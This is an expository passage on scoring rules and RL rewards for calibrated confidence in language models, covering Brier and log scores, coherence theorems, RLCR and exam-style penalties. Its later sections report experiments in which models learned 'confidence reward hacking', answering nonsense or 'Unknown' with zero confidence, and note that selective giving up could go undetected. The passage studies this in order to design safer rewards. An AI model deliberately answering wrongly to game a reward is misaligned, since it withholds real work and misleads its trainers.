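The correctness reward also has this linear form when we treat it as a score for answer frequencies. A model that gives answer $i$ with frequency $q_i$ earns $\sum_i p_i q_i$ on average. For the earlier question with 60/40 odds, it earns 0.52 if its frequencies match the odds and 0.60 if it always gives the likelier answer. These values are 1 minus the losses of 0.48 and 0.40 above. The reward pushes the model to concentrate its answers, as linear scores usually do.

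The logarithmic rule, or log score, is $-\ln q$ if the event happens and $-\ln(1-q)$ if it does not. Setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero gives $p/q = (1-p)/(1-q)$, which holds only at $q=p$, so this rule is strictly proper too. It differs from the Brier score mainly in how it treats confident mistakes:

| Confidence in a wrong answer | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
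| 90% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 100% | 1 | infinite |

The Brier score is bounded, but the log score can be infinite. Predd and colleagues show that a strictly proper rule can give an infinite penalty only for a mistake made with complete certainty. If the penalty were infinite for, say, a wrong answer given at 99%, someone whose true probability was 99% would have an infinite expected loss if they reported it honestly.

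One argument for the infinite penalty is that someone who gives an event probability zero can never recover by updating on evidence that they thought possible, as Pruss (2021) notes in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*. In reinforcement learning, though, a single infinite loss would make the average reward meaningless, so a developer has to cap the score. Treating every report above 99% as 99%, and every report below 1% as 1%, keeps the rule proper but not strictly proper, because reports of 99.5% and 100% then get the same score.

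### The general form

The Brier and log scores are two members of a large family. Let $G(p)$ be the expected reward of an honest forecaster, where reward is loss with the sign reversed. For the Brier score, $G(p)=-p(1-p)$, a U-shaped curve that is 0 at both ends and −0.25 in the middle. Now draw the tangent to the curve at the reported probability $q$. Its height at 1 is the reward if the event happens, and its height at 0 is the reward if it does not:

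$$S(q,1)=G(q)+(1-q)\,G'(q), \qquad S(q,0)=G(q)-q\,G'(q)$$

For a report of 0.65, these heights are $-(0.35)^2 = -0.1225$ and $-(0.65)^2 = -0.4225$. A forecaster whose true probability is $p$ has an expected score equal to the tangent's height at $p$. A convex curve never lies below its tangents, so this height is greatest when the tangent touches the curve at $p$, which happens when the forecaster reports $p$. Any other report $q$ lowers the expected score by the vertical distance at $p$ between the curve and the tangent at $q$, known as a Bregman divergence. For the Brier score, this distance is $(q-p)^2$.

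McCarthy found this characterization in 1956, and Savage developed it in 1971. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) proved a general version in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*. Apart from a technical condition on infinite scores, a rule is proper exactly when it comes from a convex $G$ in this way, and strictly proper exactly when $G$ is strictly convex. The log score comes from $G(p)=p\ln p+(1-p)\ln(1-p)$, whose slope becomes infinite at 0 and 1.

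A result by Schervish, which Gneiting and Raftery restate, helps in choosing between these rules. Suppose a user takes a precaution whenever the reported probability $q$ exceeds a threshold $c$. The loss is $c$ for a needless precaution and $1-c$ for a missing one, so taking the precaution is right exactly when the true probability is above $c$. Averaging this loss over all thresholds gives $(1-q)^2/2$ if the event happens and $q^2/2$ if it does not, which is half the Brier score. Weighting each threshold by $1/(c(1-c))$ gives the log score instead.

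The log score puts much more weight than the Brier score on decisions that depend on very small or very large probabilities. Reporting 1% when the true probability is 0.1% increases the expected Brier penalty by the same amount as reporting 50.9% when the true probability is 50%. Under the log score, the first error increases the expected penalty about 40 times as much as the second.

Rescaling a proper score can make it improper. Weather forecasters often use skill scores, which divide a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast by the largest possible improvement. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper, even when the underlying score is proper. GRPO also rescales rewards, dividing them by the standard deviation of the rewards in their group, so a proper reward does not by itself guarantee that the updates favour honest reports.

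### Why not reward calibration directly?

Seidenfeld (1985), in *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules*, gives three reasons against using calibration as the standard. These bear on rewards based on expected calibration error, which might seem a simpler way to get calibrated confidence. One reason is that a calibration survey means little unless we account for how its questions are related. For example, if a survey includes the negation of every question, someone who answers 50% throughout will be perfectly calibrated.

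He also objects that every coherent forecaster who gets feedback is almost certain of being calibrated eventually, so long-run calibration gives no reason to prefer one coherent opinion to another.

In the short run, a calibration score is improper. It gives a forecaster an incentive to ignore relevant evidence and report the frequency in a larger, more predictable class of cases. In the earlier weather example, the chance of rain is 90% on five humid mornings and 30% on five dry ones. The informed forecaster reports these probabilities, while the base-rate forecaster reports 60% every day.

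| Forecaster | Expected ECE over ten mornings | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Informed | 0.145 | 0.15 |
| Base rate | 0.092 | 0.24 |

The informed forecaster has the worse expected ECE because each of its two bins contains only five mornings, so chance moves the observed frequencies further from the forecasts. A reward based on ECE computed on small batches would favour the less informative forecaster, while the Brier score ranks the two correctly.

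### Scoring a distribution

For a stated distribution $q=(q_1,\dots,q_m)$ over $m$ possible answers, of which answer $i$ is correct, the two rules become

$$\text{Brier}=\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\delta_{ij}-q_j)^2, \qquad \text{log}=-\ln q_i$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $j=i$ and 0 otherwise. Both are strictly proper. With two possible answers, this Brier score is twice the one for a single probability, so figures from the two versions are not comparable.

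In the Olympics example, the model gave 55% to St. Louis, 35% to Chicago and 10% to another city. Its Brier score is $0.45^2+0.35^2+0.10^2=0.335$ and its log score is 0.60. If it had put the remaining 45% on Chicago, the Brier score would rise to 0.405, but the log score would not change because it depends only on the probability of the correct answer. Gneiting and Raftery cite a proof by Bernardo that, under regularity conditions, the log score is essentially the only proper score with this property.

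Neither rule takes account of how close a wrong answer is. If a manuscript dates from 1450, putting all the probability on 1449 scores as badly as putting it all on 1250. The continuous ranked probability score corrects this for numerical questions. For an outcome $y$, its loss is

$$E|X-y|-\tfrac{1}{2}E|X-X'|$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the stated distribution. In the earlier example, where 1250 and 1450 were equally likely, the honest distribution has a loss of 50 years whichever date is right. Putting all the probability on 1350 has a loss of 100.

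The second term, which gives credit for spread, is essential. Gneiting and Raftery discuss a criterion that does the opposite, adding the variance of the distribution to the squared error of its mean. Because this criterion penalizes spread as well as error, a forecaster does best by reporting the mean with complete certainty.

### Scoring a point answer

For a point answer, the loss should be lowest, on average, for the summary of the distribution that the question asks for. Statisticians call a scoring function with this property "consistent" for that summary, a use of the word unrelated to agreement between reports. The table gives the expected loss of three answers to the football question, where the probabilities of zero, one, two and three goals were 40%, 25%, 20% and 15%.

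| Answer | 1 if wrong, 0 if right | Absolute error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (mode) | **0.60** | 1.10 | 2.40 |
| 1 (median) | 0.75 | **0.90** | 1.20 |
| 1.1 (mean) | 1.00 | 0.93 | **1.19** |

Each loss favours a different answer.

*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows how an evaluation can mislead when the loss doesn't match the question. Gneiting simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset and compared three forecasters. A statistician who knew the process reported the true mean for each day, an optimist always said 5, and a pessimist always said 0.05. The statistician had the lowest squared error, but the pessimist had a slightly lower absolute error (0.96 against 0.97), and the optimist had the lowest error relative to the forecast. When the statistician reported the median instead, the statistician's absolute error fell to 0.86. Gneiting concludes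 that an evaluator should either announce the loss in advance or ask for a specific summary and use a loss that fits it.

For questions with a fixed set of possible answers, the most likely answer earns the highest correctness reward on average. Gneiting (2017), in *When is the mode functional the Bayes classifier?*, proves that no other way of weighting mistakes always favours the most likely answer. Partial credit, for instance, can make a less likely answer the best one. Suppose a model gives Chicago 40%, St. Louis 35% and Kansas City, Missouri 25%, and the reward is one point for the right city and half a point for a wrong city in the right state. Answering "Chicago" then earns 0.40 on average and answering "St. Louis" earns $0.35+0.5\times0.25=0.475$, so "St. Louis" is the better answer even though the model gives Chicago a higher probability.

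### Adding the scores together

Suppose we ask a model for its best answer, its full distribution and, separately, the probability that St. Louis hosted the Games. We score the answer as right or wrong, the distribution with the multi-answer Brier score and the probability with the ordinary Brier score, then add the three losses. The expected total is lowest only when each expected loss is as low as possible. The reports that achieve this all summarize the same true distribution, so they agree with one another.

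Suppose the true probabilities are 55% for St. Louis, 35% for Chicago and 10% for another city. If a model answers "Chicago", states the correct distribution and separately gives St. Louis 70%, its expected loss is 0.2225 above the minimum. The answer adds $0.55-0.35=0.20$ and the separate probability adds $(0.70-0.55)^2=0.0225$. Comparing the answer and the separate probability directly with the stated distribution would produce the same penalties, but only because that distribution is correct.

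Suppose the model answers "St. Louis", states a distribution of 70%, 25% and 5%, and separately gives St. Louis 70%. Its reports agree, so a consistency penalty would be zero, but the joint score is 0.0575 worse than the optimum. The joint score measures each report's distance from the truth, and it guarantees agreement only when those distances are zero.

The separate probability here refers to a fixed event. Scoring a model's verbal confidence in its own answer needs more care, because the model can change the event by changing its answer.

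Some summaries of a distribution, such as its variance, can only be scored jointly with others. A quantity that is certain to be 0 has zero variance, and so does one that is certain to be 10. A loss that made zero the best variance report in both cases would also make it the best report for a fifty-fifty mixture of the two, because the expected loss for the mixture is the average of the other two. But the mixture has a variance of 25, so no loss for variance alone can work, as Fissler and Ziegel (2015) explain in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*. A loss for the mean and variance together can work. One example is $(m-y)^2+(v+m^2-y^2)^2$ for a reported mean $m$ and variance $v$. A developer who wants a model to report an estimate and its spread therefore has to score the two together.

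### Incoherent reports lose whatever happens

Under the joint score, an incoherent pair of reports on a statement and its negation always has a higher loss than the nearest coherent pair, which is a stronger property than agreement at the optimum. Suppose a model gives 0.7 to a statement A and 0.5 to its negation. Its total Brier loss is $0.3^2+0.5^2=0.34$ if A is true and $0.7^2+0.5^2=0.74$ if A is false. Subtracting 0.1 from each report gives the nearest coherent pair, 0.6 and 0.4, which lowers the loss to 0.32 if A is true and 0.72 if A is false.

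| Reports for A and not-A | Loss if A is true | Loss if A is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.5 (original) | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 (nearest coherent pair) | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 (keep the first report) | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 (keep the second report) | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The nearest coherent pair is better by 0.02 in both cases, which is the squared distance moved, $0.1^2+0.1^2$. On a graph with the two reports as axes, the coherent pairs form a line whose ends are the two possible outcomes, (1, 0) and (0, 1). The move to the nearest point is perpendicular to this line, so by Pythagoras it reduces the squared distance to every point on the line by the same amount.

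For each incoherent set of reports, some coherent set has a lower total loss however events turn out. No coherent set can be beaten in this way. De Finetti discovered this for squared error, and Predd and colleagues proved it for every continuous, strictly proper rule and any finite list of events.

The general proof uses the same geometry. Each possible state of the world is a list of zeros and ones, and a set of reports is coherent exactly when it is a weighted average of those lists. The coherent reports therefore form a convex shape with the possible outcomes at its corners. For any strictly proper rule, the total loss is a Bregman divergence from the outcome to the reports, plus a term that the reports don't affect. Moving incoherent reports to the nearest point of the convex shape reduces the divergence from every corner by at least the divergence from the new reports to the old ones.

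The gain can be larger than that minimum. Predd and colleagues consider reports of 0.95 for an event E and 0.55 for an event F that must happen whenever E does. The nearest coherent pair is 0.75 for both, at a squared distance of 0.08. The gain equals this minimum if both events happen or neither does, but it is 0.48 if only F happens.

The nearest coherent point depends on the scoring rule. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) derives the replacement for the log score by shifting the log-odds of both reports by the same amount. The pair 0.7 and 0.5 becomes 0.604 and 0.396, which raises the total score by 0.043 whether or not A is true.

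The theorem also holds for proper scores that are not sums over separate events. Pettigrew announced this extension with a flawed proof, and Nielsen and Pruss later gave correct ones. Pruss also showed that the score need not be completely continuous, but that some continuity condition is necessary.

The guarantee applies to the total loss, so the loss on a single report can rise. If A is true, moving the report on A from 0.7 to 0.6 raises its loss from 0.09 to 0.16, while the loss on the other report falls from 0.25 to 0.16. A coherent pair of reports can also have a higher total loss than an incoherent pair. If A is true, the coherent reports 0.1 and 0.9 have a total loss of 1.62, compared with 0.34 for the original incoherent pair. The theorem covers only the probabilities of events, so it does not apply directly to tests that use conditional probabilities, such as Potash's.

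### When a separate penalty can still matter

Suppose we add a penalty to a strictly proper score, and the penalty is zero for coherent reports and positive for all others. The true probabilities minimize the expected score and are coherent, so they also minimize the expected sum, however large the penalty. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, extends the domination theorem to penalties based on only some of the laws of probability, and concludes that such a penalty doesn't trade off against accuracy at the optimum. It also adds nothing there, because a model that has fully minimized a proper score on a set of related questions is already coherent.

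A separate penalty for inconsistency can help when nobody knows the answers. A forecast for 2030 has no Brier score yet, but anyone can check whether the probabilities of an event and its negation sum to 1, although the contrarian in the weather example would pass this check.

Another gap appears when the same question comes up in two contexts and no part of a model's training compares its answers. Dragonevskiy shows this for the log score on text, the usual pretraining objective. Suppose half the training text comes from an author who asserts a claim and half from one who denies it. The first writes formally 70% of the time and the second 30%. The best text predictor gives the claim a probability of 70% after a formal prompt and 30% after a casual one. More data would not close the gap, because each figure is a correct prediction of what the text will say.

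Dragonevskiy anticipates the objection that style is evidence about the author, so the predictor is not irrational to use it. He replies that a user's choice of style is no evidence about whether the claim is true. This is right, but the problem comes more from the training target than from the lack of a comparison between contexts. If training scored both answers against whether the claim is true, and style carried no information about that, the best strategy would be to report the same probability in both contexts. Penalizing differences between contexts is therefore most useful where training rewards predicting text or scores answers in only one context.

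Real training also stops short of the optimum, and a proper score gives only a weak signal against small incoherences. In the example above, the incoherence adds 0.02 to the loss, while the total loss differs by 0.40 depending on whether A is true. If A is true, reports of 0.9 and 0.2 have a loss of only 0.05, so an update on that question favours them over the coherent 0.6 and 0.4. The score favours coherence only on average over many questions. A penalty on the sum of the two reports gives the same signal whether or not A is true, so models could learn from it faster.

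A network might satisfy the penalty in a way that increases its loss. All three coherent pairs in the table above have a penalty of zero, but only the nearest one is sure to improve on the original reports. Lowering the 0.5 report to 0.3 and keeping the other at 0.7 raises the loss from 0.74 to 0.98 if A is false. Lowering the 0.7 report to 0.5 and keeping the other at 0.5 raises the loss from 0.34 to 0.50 if A is true. If one report is easier for the network to change than the other, training on the penalty may produce either result, and only a score against the truth can correct it.

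## Rewarding an answer and its confidence together

A weather forecaster can't make it rain, so the only way to improve an expected Brier score is to report a better probability. A language model stating its confidence in its own answer can also affect whether that answer is right. If it answers nonsense and reports a confidence of 0, the answer will almost certainly be wrong, which makes the Brier score perfect.

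Suppose a model's best answer has a 30% chance of being right. Giving that answer with 30% confidence has an expected Brier penalty of $0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.21$, while giving nonsense with zero confidence has no penalty. A proper score used as the whole reward therefore favours nonsense whenever the model is at all unsure. Tan and colleagues use the term "confidence reward hacking" for deliberately answering wrongly with low confidence to get a higher reward than an honest attempt would.

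Models do learn this strategy. Damani and colleagues took a model trained with the correctness reward to 63% accuracy on HotpotQA and continued its training with the Brier score as the only reward. The model began giving empty or trivial answers with confidence 0, so its accuracy fell to zero while its Brier score and ECE were both a perfect 0.00. In a second run, they applied the updates only to the part of the response after the answer, which kept the Brier score from affecting the answer, and accuracy stayed at 62.0%. The alternative is to add a reward for correct answers to a reward for honest confidence and train on the sum.

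### The RLCR reward

Let $y$ be 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $c$ be its verbal confidence. RLCR, the method of Damani and colleagues, uses the reward

$$R = y - (c-y)^2$$

When a model states confidence $c$, a right answer receives a reward of $1-(1-c)^2$ and a wrong one receives $-c^2$. At 90% confidence, these rewards are 0.99 and −0.81, and at 50% they are 0.75 and −0.25. At 0% confidence, both are zero.

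If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p\bigl[1-(1-c)^2\bigr] - (1-p)c^2 = 2pc - c^2 = p^2 - (c-p)^2$$

Both halves of their theorem follow from the last expression. For any given answer, $p$ is fixed and the squared term is zero only at $c=p$, so honest confidence maximizes the expected reward. That maximum is $p^2$, which increases with $p$, so the best answer is the one most likely to be right.

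In the Olympics example, a model that gives St. Louis a 55% chance and Chicago 35% earns an average reward of 0.3025 for answering "St. Louis" with 55% confidence and 0.1225 for answering "Chicago" with 35% confidence. It earns nothing for a nonsense answer with 0% confidence. In the experiments, models trained with RLCR were nearly as accurate as those trained with the correctness reward, and much better calibrated.

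However, the incentive to be right is weak on very hard questions. Raising the chance of a right answer from 5% to 10% adds 0.05 to the expected correctness reward but only 0.0075 to the expected RLCR reward.

### Why the log score fails

The same approach works with some other proper scores. Suppose a right answer earns a bonus $\lambda$ and the model pays a proper penalty $S(c,y)$. An honest model then expects

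$$W(p) = \lambda p - p\,S(p,1) - (1-p)\,S(p,0)$$

Raising $p$ also changes the honest report, but a small change in the report has no first-order effect at the optimum. The slope is therefore

$$W'(p) = \lambda - \bigl[S(p,1) - S(p,0)\bigr]$$

The bracketed term is the extra penalty for being right rather than wrong, which is positive when confidence is low. Giving the most likely answer is the model's best choice for all probabilities only if the bonus is always at least as large as this extra penalty.

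For the Brier score, the bracket is $(1-p)^2-p^2 = 1-2p$, which never exceeds 1, so RLCR's bonus of 1 is just large enough. For the log score, it is $\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$, which is 4.6 at a confidence of 1% and 6.9 at 0.1%. It grows without limit as $p$ approaches 0, so no finite bonus is enough.

The table compares five rewards for a model whose best answer has a 30% chance of being right. Brier-2 is the RLCR reward with the Brier penalty doubled, and Log-1 is the correctness reward minus the log score.

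| Reward | If right | If wrong | Honest attempt at 30% | Deliberate error at confidence 0 | Honest attempt pays when $p$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | $1$ | $0$ | 0.30 | 0 | 0% |
| Brier alone | $-(1-c)^2$ | $-c^2$ | −0.21 | 0 | never |
| Brier-1 (RLCR) | $1-(1-c)^2$ | $-c^2$ | 0.09 | 0 | 0% |
| Brier-2 | $1-2(1-c)^2$ | $-2c^2$ | −0.12 | 0 | 50% |
| Log-1 | $1+\ln c$ | $\ln(1-c)$ | −0.31 | 0 | 64.8% |

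Even a bounded score becomes hackable if its weight is too high, as with Brier-2. The log score, however, becomes safe with a small weight and a floor on confidence. Tan and colleagues multiplied it by $1/\ln 202$, about 0.19, and rescaled the model's confidences, which were whole numbers from 0 to 100, so that the lowest counted as 1/202. With this weight and floor, a right answer always earns more than a wrong one.

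### A test for any reward

Tan and colleagues characterize the safe rewards in general. A right answer earns $f(c)$ and a wrong one earns $g(c)$, where both functions are smooth, and the expected reward is $E(c,p) = p f(c) + (1-p) g(c)$. They set three conditions:

- Interpretability: as confidence rises, the reward for a right answer never falls and the reward for a wrong one never rises.
- Proper scoring: for every $p$, reporting $c=p$ gives the highest expected reward.
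- Best effort: the honest reward $E(p,p)$ never falls as $p$ rises.

The third condition is needed because a model can always lower its own chance of being right. A model with a 60% chance can cut it to 30% by giving nonsense answers half the time. If honest models received more reward at 30% than at 60%, giving nonsense answers would increase the model's reward.

A reward meets all three conditions exactly when there is a function $h$ with

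$$h(c) = \frac{f'(c)}{c-1} = \frac{g'(c)}{c} \le 0$$

for every $c$ between 0 and 1, and $f \ge g$ as $c$ approaches 0. The proof is short. If $c=p$ is the best report, the slope of the expected reward must be zero there, so $p f'(p) + (1-p) g'(p) = 0$. Rearranging this gives the two equal fractions. The slope at any other report is then $(c-p)h(c)$. With $h \le 0$, the expected reward never falls as $c$ rises towards $p$ and never rises beyond it, so honesty is optimal.

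Whether the reward encourages best effort depends on the slope of the honest reward, which is $f(p)-g(p)$. Since $f$ never falls and $g$ never rises, this gap is smallest at the lowest $p$, so we only need to check it there. If $h$ is strictly negative everywhere, honest confidence is the only optimum and a higher chance of being right always earns more.

For a Brier penalty with weight $k$, $h=-2k$ and the gap at the low end is $1-k$, so the reward is safe up to a weight of 1, which is the weight RLCR uses. The correctness reward has $h=0$. It passes the weak version of the test because deliberate errors never increase the reward, but it does not encourage honest confidence.

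Tan and colleagues credit the condition on the slopes to a 1966 paper by Shuford, Albert and Massengill on measuring probabilities. That paper also covers a forecaster who offers several answers and gets a fixed bonus if the right one is among them. Tan and colleagues allow only one answer but let the bonus vary with confidence, and they add the best-effort condition.

### Hacking in training

To see whether hacking happens in practice, Tan and colleagues trained the three-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with different rewards. They used a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, because that division can itself distort confidence.

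Each question in the HotpotQA-Modified dataset comes with eight paragraphs. Easy questions keep both paragraphs needed for the answer, medium ones keep one, and hard ones keep neither. DeepMath and BigMath are collections of mathematics problems. The table shows the percentage of test questions answered correctly. Log-0.19 is the log reward with the small weight.

| Reward | HotpotQA-Modified, easy | HotpotQA-Modified, medium | HotpotQA-Modified, hard | DeepMath, easy | BigMath, hard |
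|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 | 53.1 | 32.3 |
| Brier-1 (RLCR) | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 | 51.1 | 31.2 |
| Log-0.19 | 62.7 | 42.0 | 20.9 | 53.3 | 31.4 |
| Brier-2 | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 | 0.0 | 31.9 |
| Log-1 | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 27.5 |

On HotpotQA-Modified, training with Brier-2 instead of the correctness reward reduced the number of right answers by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. The theory predicts this difference because an honest attempt at a hard question is less likely to reach the 50% threshold. Log-1, which has a higher threshold, caused a larger reduction. On DeepMath, both rewards reduced accuracy to about zero at every difficulty level. By the end of training, the models that hacked the reward sometimes answered "Unknown" with confidence 0.

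Selective hacking could be hard to notice. If a model gives up on hard questions while improving on the rest, its overall accuracy may still rise during training.

The results on BigMath fit the prediction less well. With Brier-2, the model should have given up on most of the hard problems, since even the correctness reward raised accuracy on them to only 32%. Instead it kept trying, and its accuracy was almost as high. Tan and colleagues leave open when hacking emerges. A plausible explanation is that a model that never tries giving up can't learn that giving up would increase its reward.

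Damani and colleagues' experiments with Log-1 are consistent with this. They built a guessing game in which one of five options comes up each round, with fixed but hidden probabilities. The model saw up to five past rounds and had to predict the next. The prompt also said it could answer −1 with confidence 0 if it was really unsure. With RLCR, the model predicted 34.4% of the rounds correctly. With Log-1, it answered −1 almost every time and got none right.

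They then trained the same seven-billion-parameter model with Log-1 on their own version of HotpotQA-Modified, where nothing in the prompt suggested giving up. Accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for RLCR, and they saw no sign of hacking. But they measured accuracy on test questions that had both relevant paragraphs, where hacking is least advantageous, so a model that gave up only on harder questions could go undetected. The smaller model in Tan and colleagues' experiment collapsed even on the easy questions, so model size or training details probably matter too.

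### Exams with a penalty for wrong answers

In their *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues propose scoring a model like a student who may leave exam questions blank. They choose a threshold $t$ and give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and $-t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, its average score is $(p-t)/(1-t)$, which is positive exactly when $p$ is above $t$. A wrong answer loses 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. (Their 2025 preprint gives 2 points for 75%, but that penalty would put the threshold at 67%.) An equivalent version doesn't penalize errors and gives $t$ points for abstaining.

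They also want each question to come with its scoring rule, because the right confidence threshold depends on the use. A mistake about how much weight an elevator can carry is worse than a wrong guess at what an acronym means. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly everything and got more than three-quarters wrong, but it was still slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini in the usual test. With the scoring rule in the prompts, GPT-5-mini became more accurate than o4-mini, presumably because it guessed more when told that a blank would earn nothing.

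An exam with one threshold reveals only whether the model's confidence is above or below it. To reward a full range of confidences, we can imagine many exams with different thresholds. The model answers once and states a confidence $c$. A grader enters the answer in every exam whose threshold is below $c$ and leaves the others blank. If the exam with threshold $t$ has weight $w(t)$, the total rewards are

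$$f(c) = \int_0^c w(t)\,dt, \qquad g(c) = -\int_0^c w(t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt$$

Two groups, one led by Jiayun Wu and the other by Sean Wu, developed rewards of this kind. Tan and colleagues prove that all such rewards pass their test if the weights are continuous and never negative and the integrals are finite. The rewards pass because a model that reports confidence 0 leaves every exam blank and earns nothing, whereas an honest model answers only the exams in which its answer gains points on average. A higher chance of being right increases the gain in each of those exams.

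RLCR is the member of this family with weights $w(t) = 2(1-t)$. The integrals then give its rewards, $2c-c^2$ for a right answer and $-c^2$ for a wrong one. Three-quarters of the weight is on thresholds below 50%, where a wrong answer loses less than a right one gains. Equal weights give $f(c)=c$ and $g(c)=c+\ln(1-c)$. Sean Wu's group proposed this reward, and Tan and colleagues call it the Brier-log hybrid because it behaves like half of the RLCR reward at low confidence and like the log score near certainty.

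Conversely, every reward that passes the test is an average over such exams plus a constant for right answers and a constant for wrong answers, with the first at least as large as the second. The correctness reward is the case where the exams have no weight and only the constant for right answers remains. Adding a bonus to a proper score and penalizing wrong answers on an exam therefore lead to the same set of rewards.

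A developer may also want a model to abstain when its chance of being right is below, say, 30%. Tan and colleagues suggest subtracting from $f$ and $g$ their values at that threshold. For RLCR, a right answer then earns $2c-c^2-0.51$ and a wrong one earns $0.09-c^2$, so the expected reward for reporting confidence honestly is $(p-0.3)^2$. They conclude that abstaining is better below 30% and answering is better above it.

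This doesn't quite hold if an abstention counts as a wrong answer and the model may report confidence 0. Abstaining then earns 0.09, and an honest attempt earns less if its chance of being right is below 60%, so the model would abstain on far more questions than the developer intended. Counting every confidence below 30% as 30% fixes this, because an abstention then earns 0 and any honest attempt above the threshold earns more.

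### Leaning towards over- or underconfidence

All strictly safe rewards have the same optimum, but they differ in how much they penalize misreported confidence. RLCR gives the same penalty for overstating confidence as for understating it by the same amount, while the Brier-log hybrid penalizes overstating more.

Tan and colleagues built two families of rewards around RLCR, called Overconfidence-$k$ and Underconfidence-$k$, in which a larger $k$ means a stronger bias. The table shows the expected loss from reporting 90% or 50% when the true chance is 70%. The last column shows average confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points, after training on BigMath.

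| Reward | Loss from reporting 90% | Loss from reporting 50% | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 | +31.7 |
| Overconfidence-1000 | 0.004 | 0.006 | +18.3 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.018 | 0.024 | +3.8 |
| Brier-1 (RLCR) | 0.040 | 0.040 | +2.4 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 0.081 | 0.049 | −4.2 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.130 | 0.047 | +0.5 |

The function $h$ explains the asymmetry. The reward changes with the report at the rate $(c-p)h(c)$, so a misreport loses more reward where $h$ is larger. For RLCR, $h$ is 2 everywhere. For the hybrid, it is $1/(1-c)$, which is 2 at a confidence of 50% and 10 at 90%. In terms of exams, an overconfident model answers some that it should have left blank, and the hybrid puts more weight than RLCR on the exams with high thresholds, where a wrong answer loses the most points.

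The trained models broadly follow the predicted order, except that the hybrid should have produced the lowest confidence and did not. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out in these averages. The RLCR model's confidence was 9 points too low on easy problems, so its confidence on hard problems must have been well above its accuracy.

The expected reward is linear in $p$, the model's chance of being right, so if $p$ is equally likely to be 60% or 80%, the best report is 70% under any of the strictly safe rewards. Tan and colleagues suggest that a model unsure of $p$ has a reason to shift its stated confidence towards the error with the smaller penalty, but this doesn't follow from the reward alone. Such a shift can arise if the stated confidence varies randomly around its target, because aiming slightly towards the side with the smaller penalty then reduces the average loss.

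Overconfidence can also arise if training stops too early. Before reinforcement learning, the model's confidence on BigMath averaged 95% and its accuracy was 25%. Accuracy later rose to about 67%. At a confidence of 95% and a true chance of 67%, the slope pulling confidence down is 0.05 for Overconfidence-1000, 0.56 for RLCR and 5.6 for the hybrid. Training lasted 500 steps with each reward, so part of the overconfidence under Overconfidence-1000 may be left over from before reinforcement learning.

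The hybrid strongly discourages overconfidence, but it also gives the model less incentive to be right. When the model reports its confidence honestly, the slope of its expected reward with respect to $p$ at $p=0.3$ is 1 under the correctness reward, 0.6 under RLCR and 0.36 under the hybrid. This may be why the hybrid reached only 33% accuracy on easy DeepMath problems, against 51% for RLCR, although a deliberate error never increases the expected reward under either.

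## What reinforcement learning for calibrated confidence has achieved

Reinforcement learning has greatly reduced overconfidence on questions like those in the training data, usually with little loss of accuracy. The improvement is smaller on unfamiliar questions, where the trained models remain overconfident.

### RLCR on familiar and unfamiliar questions

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with RLCR on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA-Modified, sampling 32 responses to each. Each response contained reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence score. For comparison, they trained the same model with the correctness reward alone, then trained a second network of the same size to predict whether that model's answers were right. The table shows results on HotpotQA and averages over six other datasets, which cover trivia, mathematics, science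 and common sense.

| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other datasets, accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward and second network | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR's HotpotQA result is weaker than its ECE of 0.03 suggests. Its Brier score was 0.21, and a model with the same accuracy that reported 62% confidence in every answer would score $0.621 \times 0.379 = 0.235$. The correctness reward gave a Brier score of 0.37, so most of RLCR's improvement comes from matching average confidence to accuracy, and a smaller part comes from giving correct answers higher confidence than incorrect ones.

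An ECE of 0.21 on the other datasets is still high, and results varied widely around the averages. On CommonsenseQA, for example, every method was right about 90% of the time, so the model trained with the correctness reward, which reported 85% to 100% confidence on everything, looked well calibrated there by accident.

RLCR also improved calibration in other experiments, though not always by as much. With OLMo-2-7B, it had an ECE of 0.09 on HotpotQA, against 0.38 for the correctness reward. With Qwen3-8B, the improvement was only from 0.36 to 0.23. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used a reward that is algebraically the same as RLCR's on factual questions. ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The model's Brier score of 0.166 is well below 0.230, the best score a constant confidence could get at that accuracy,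 so the model did learn to give higher confidence to correct answers than to wrong ones.

RLCR changes both the reward and the prompt, which asks the model for a written analysis of its uncertainty. To separate the effects of these changes, Damani and colleagues added the analysis to the model trained with the correctness reward and removed it from the RLCR model.

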